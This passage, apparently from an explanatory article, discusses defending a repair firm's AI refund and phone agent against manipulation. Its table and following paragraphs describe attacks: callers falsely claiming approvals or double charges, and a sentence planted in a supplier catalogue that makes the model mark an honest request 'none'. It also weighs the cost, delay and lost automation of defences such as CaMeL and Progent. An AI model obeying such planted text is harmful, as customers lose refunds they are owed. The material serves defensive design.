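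| A caller says aloud that billing has approved a $500 refund | The extracted field records an approval, and the agent drafts $500 | The model can return only a reason; the amount comes from billing and approval from code or staff | A wrong reason, or a misleading transcript that staff read |
| A caller falsely claims that the firm charged twice | The model records the lie accurately, and the agent drafts the refund | The billing system shows one payment, so the function refuses | Lies that no record can disprove, such as a claim that the repair failed |

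Staff see most of the remaining attacks. However, a planted sentence could make the model answer `none`, so that an honest customer's request disappears. The sentence could be in the supplier's catalogue, without the caller knowing. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the calls marked `none`.

The firm should also log every refusal. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can reveal it early. For example, twenty refused refunds from one phone number in a night would be worth investigating.

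### Cost, delay and lost automation

Designs that isolate untrusted text can require a lot of computation. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and in Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Someone also has to write and update the policies, which worries Willison even after two decades in application security.

These drawbacks apply mainly to agents that have to handle almost any request. The repair firm makes one short model call per transcript and runs a dozen lines of ordinary code. It could handle double charges without the model by searching the billing system for duplicate payments every night and refunding them before anyone complains.

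Delay hardly matters for refunds that the firm processes overnight, though a disputed refund may now wait until a staff member is free. It matters more during a phone call, when a second model or an identity check would keep the caller waiting. The firm can let the phone agent quote the price of a pump immediately and run the checks only for tools that change an account or reveal personal details.

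The loss of automation is the most serious objection. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, strict policies prevented about half of the work agents could otherwise do. Stronger models recover some of that work, as FIDES's travel results with o1 show, and endorsement recovers more. But some of those banking tasks require an agent to follow any payment instructions in a document, which a firm should want to prevent.

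At the repair firm, the function can settle double charges of up to $100 by itself. If 30 other requests a night each took an employee three minutes, they would take up an hour and a half of staff time a day. The firm could reduce that by connecting more records, for example by checking claims of missed visits against the technicians' schedule. Claims about faulty repairs would still need a person, because the firm has no record to check them against.
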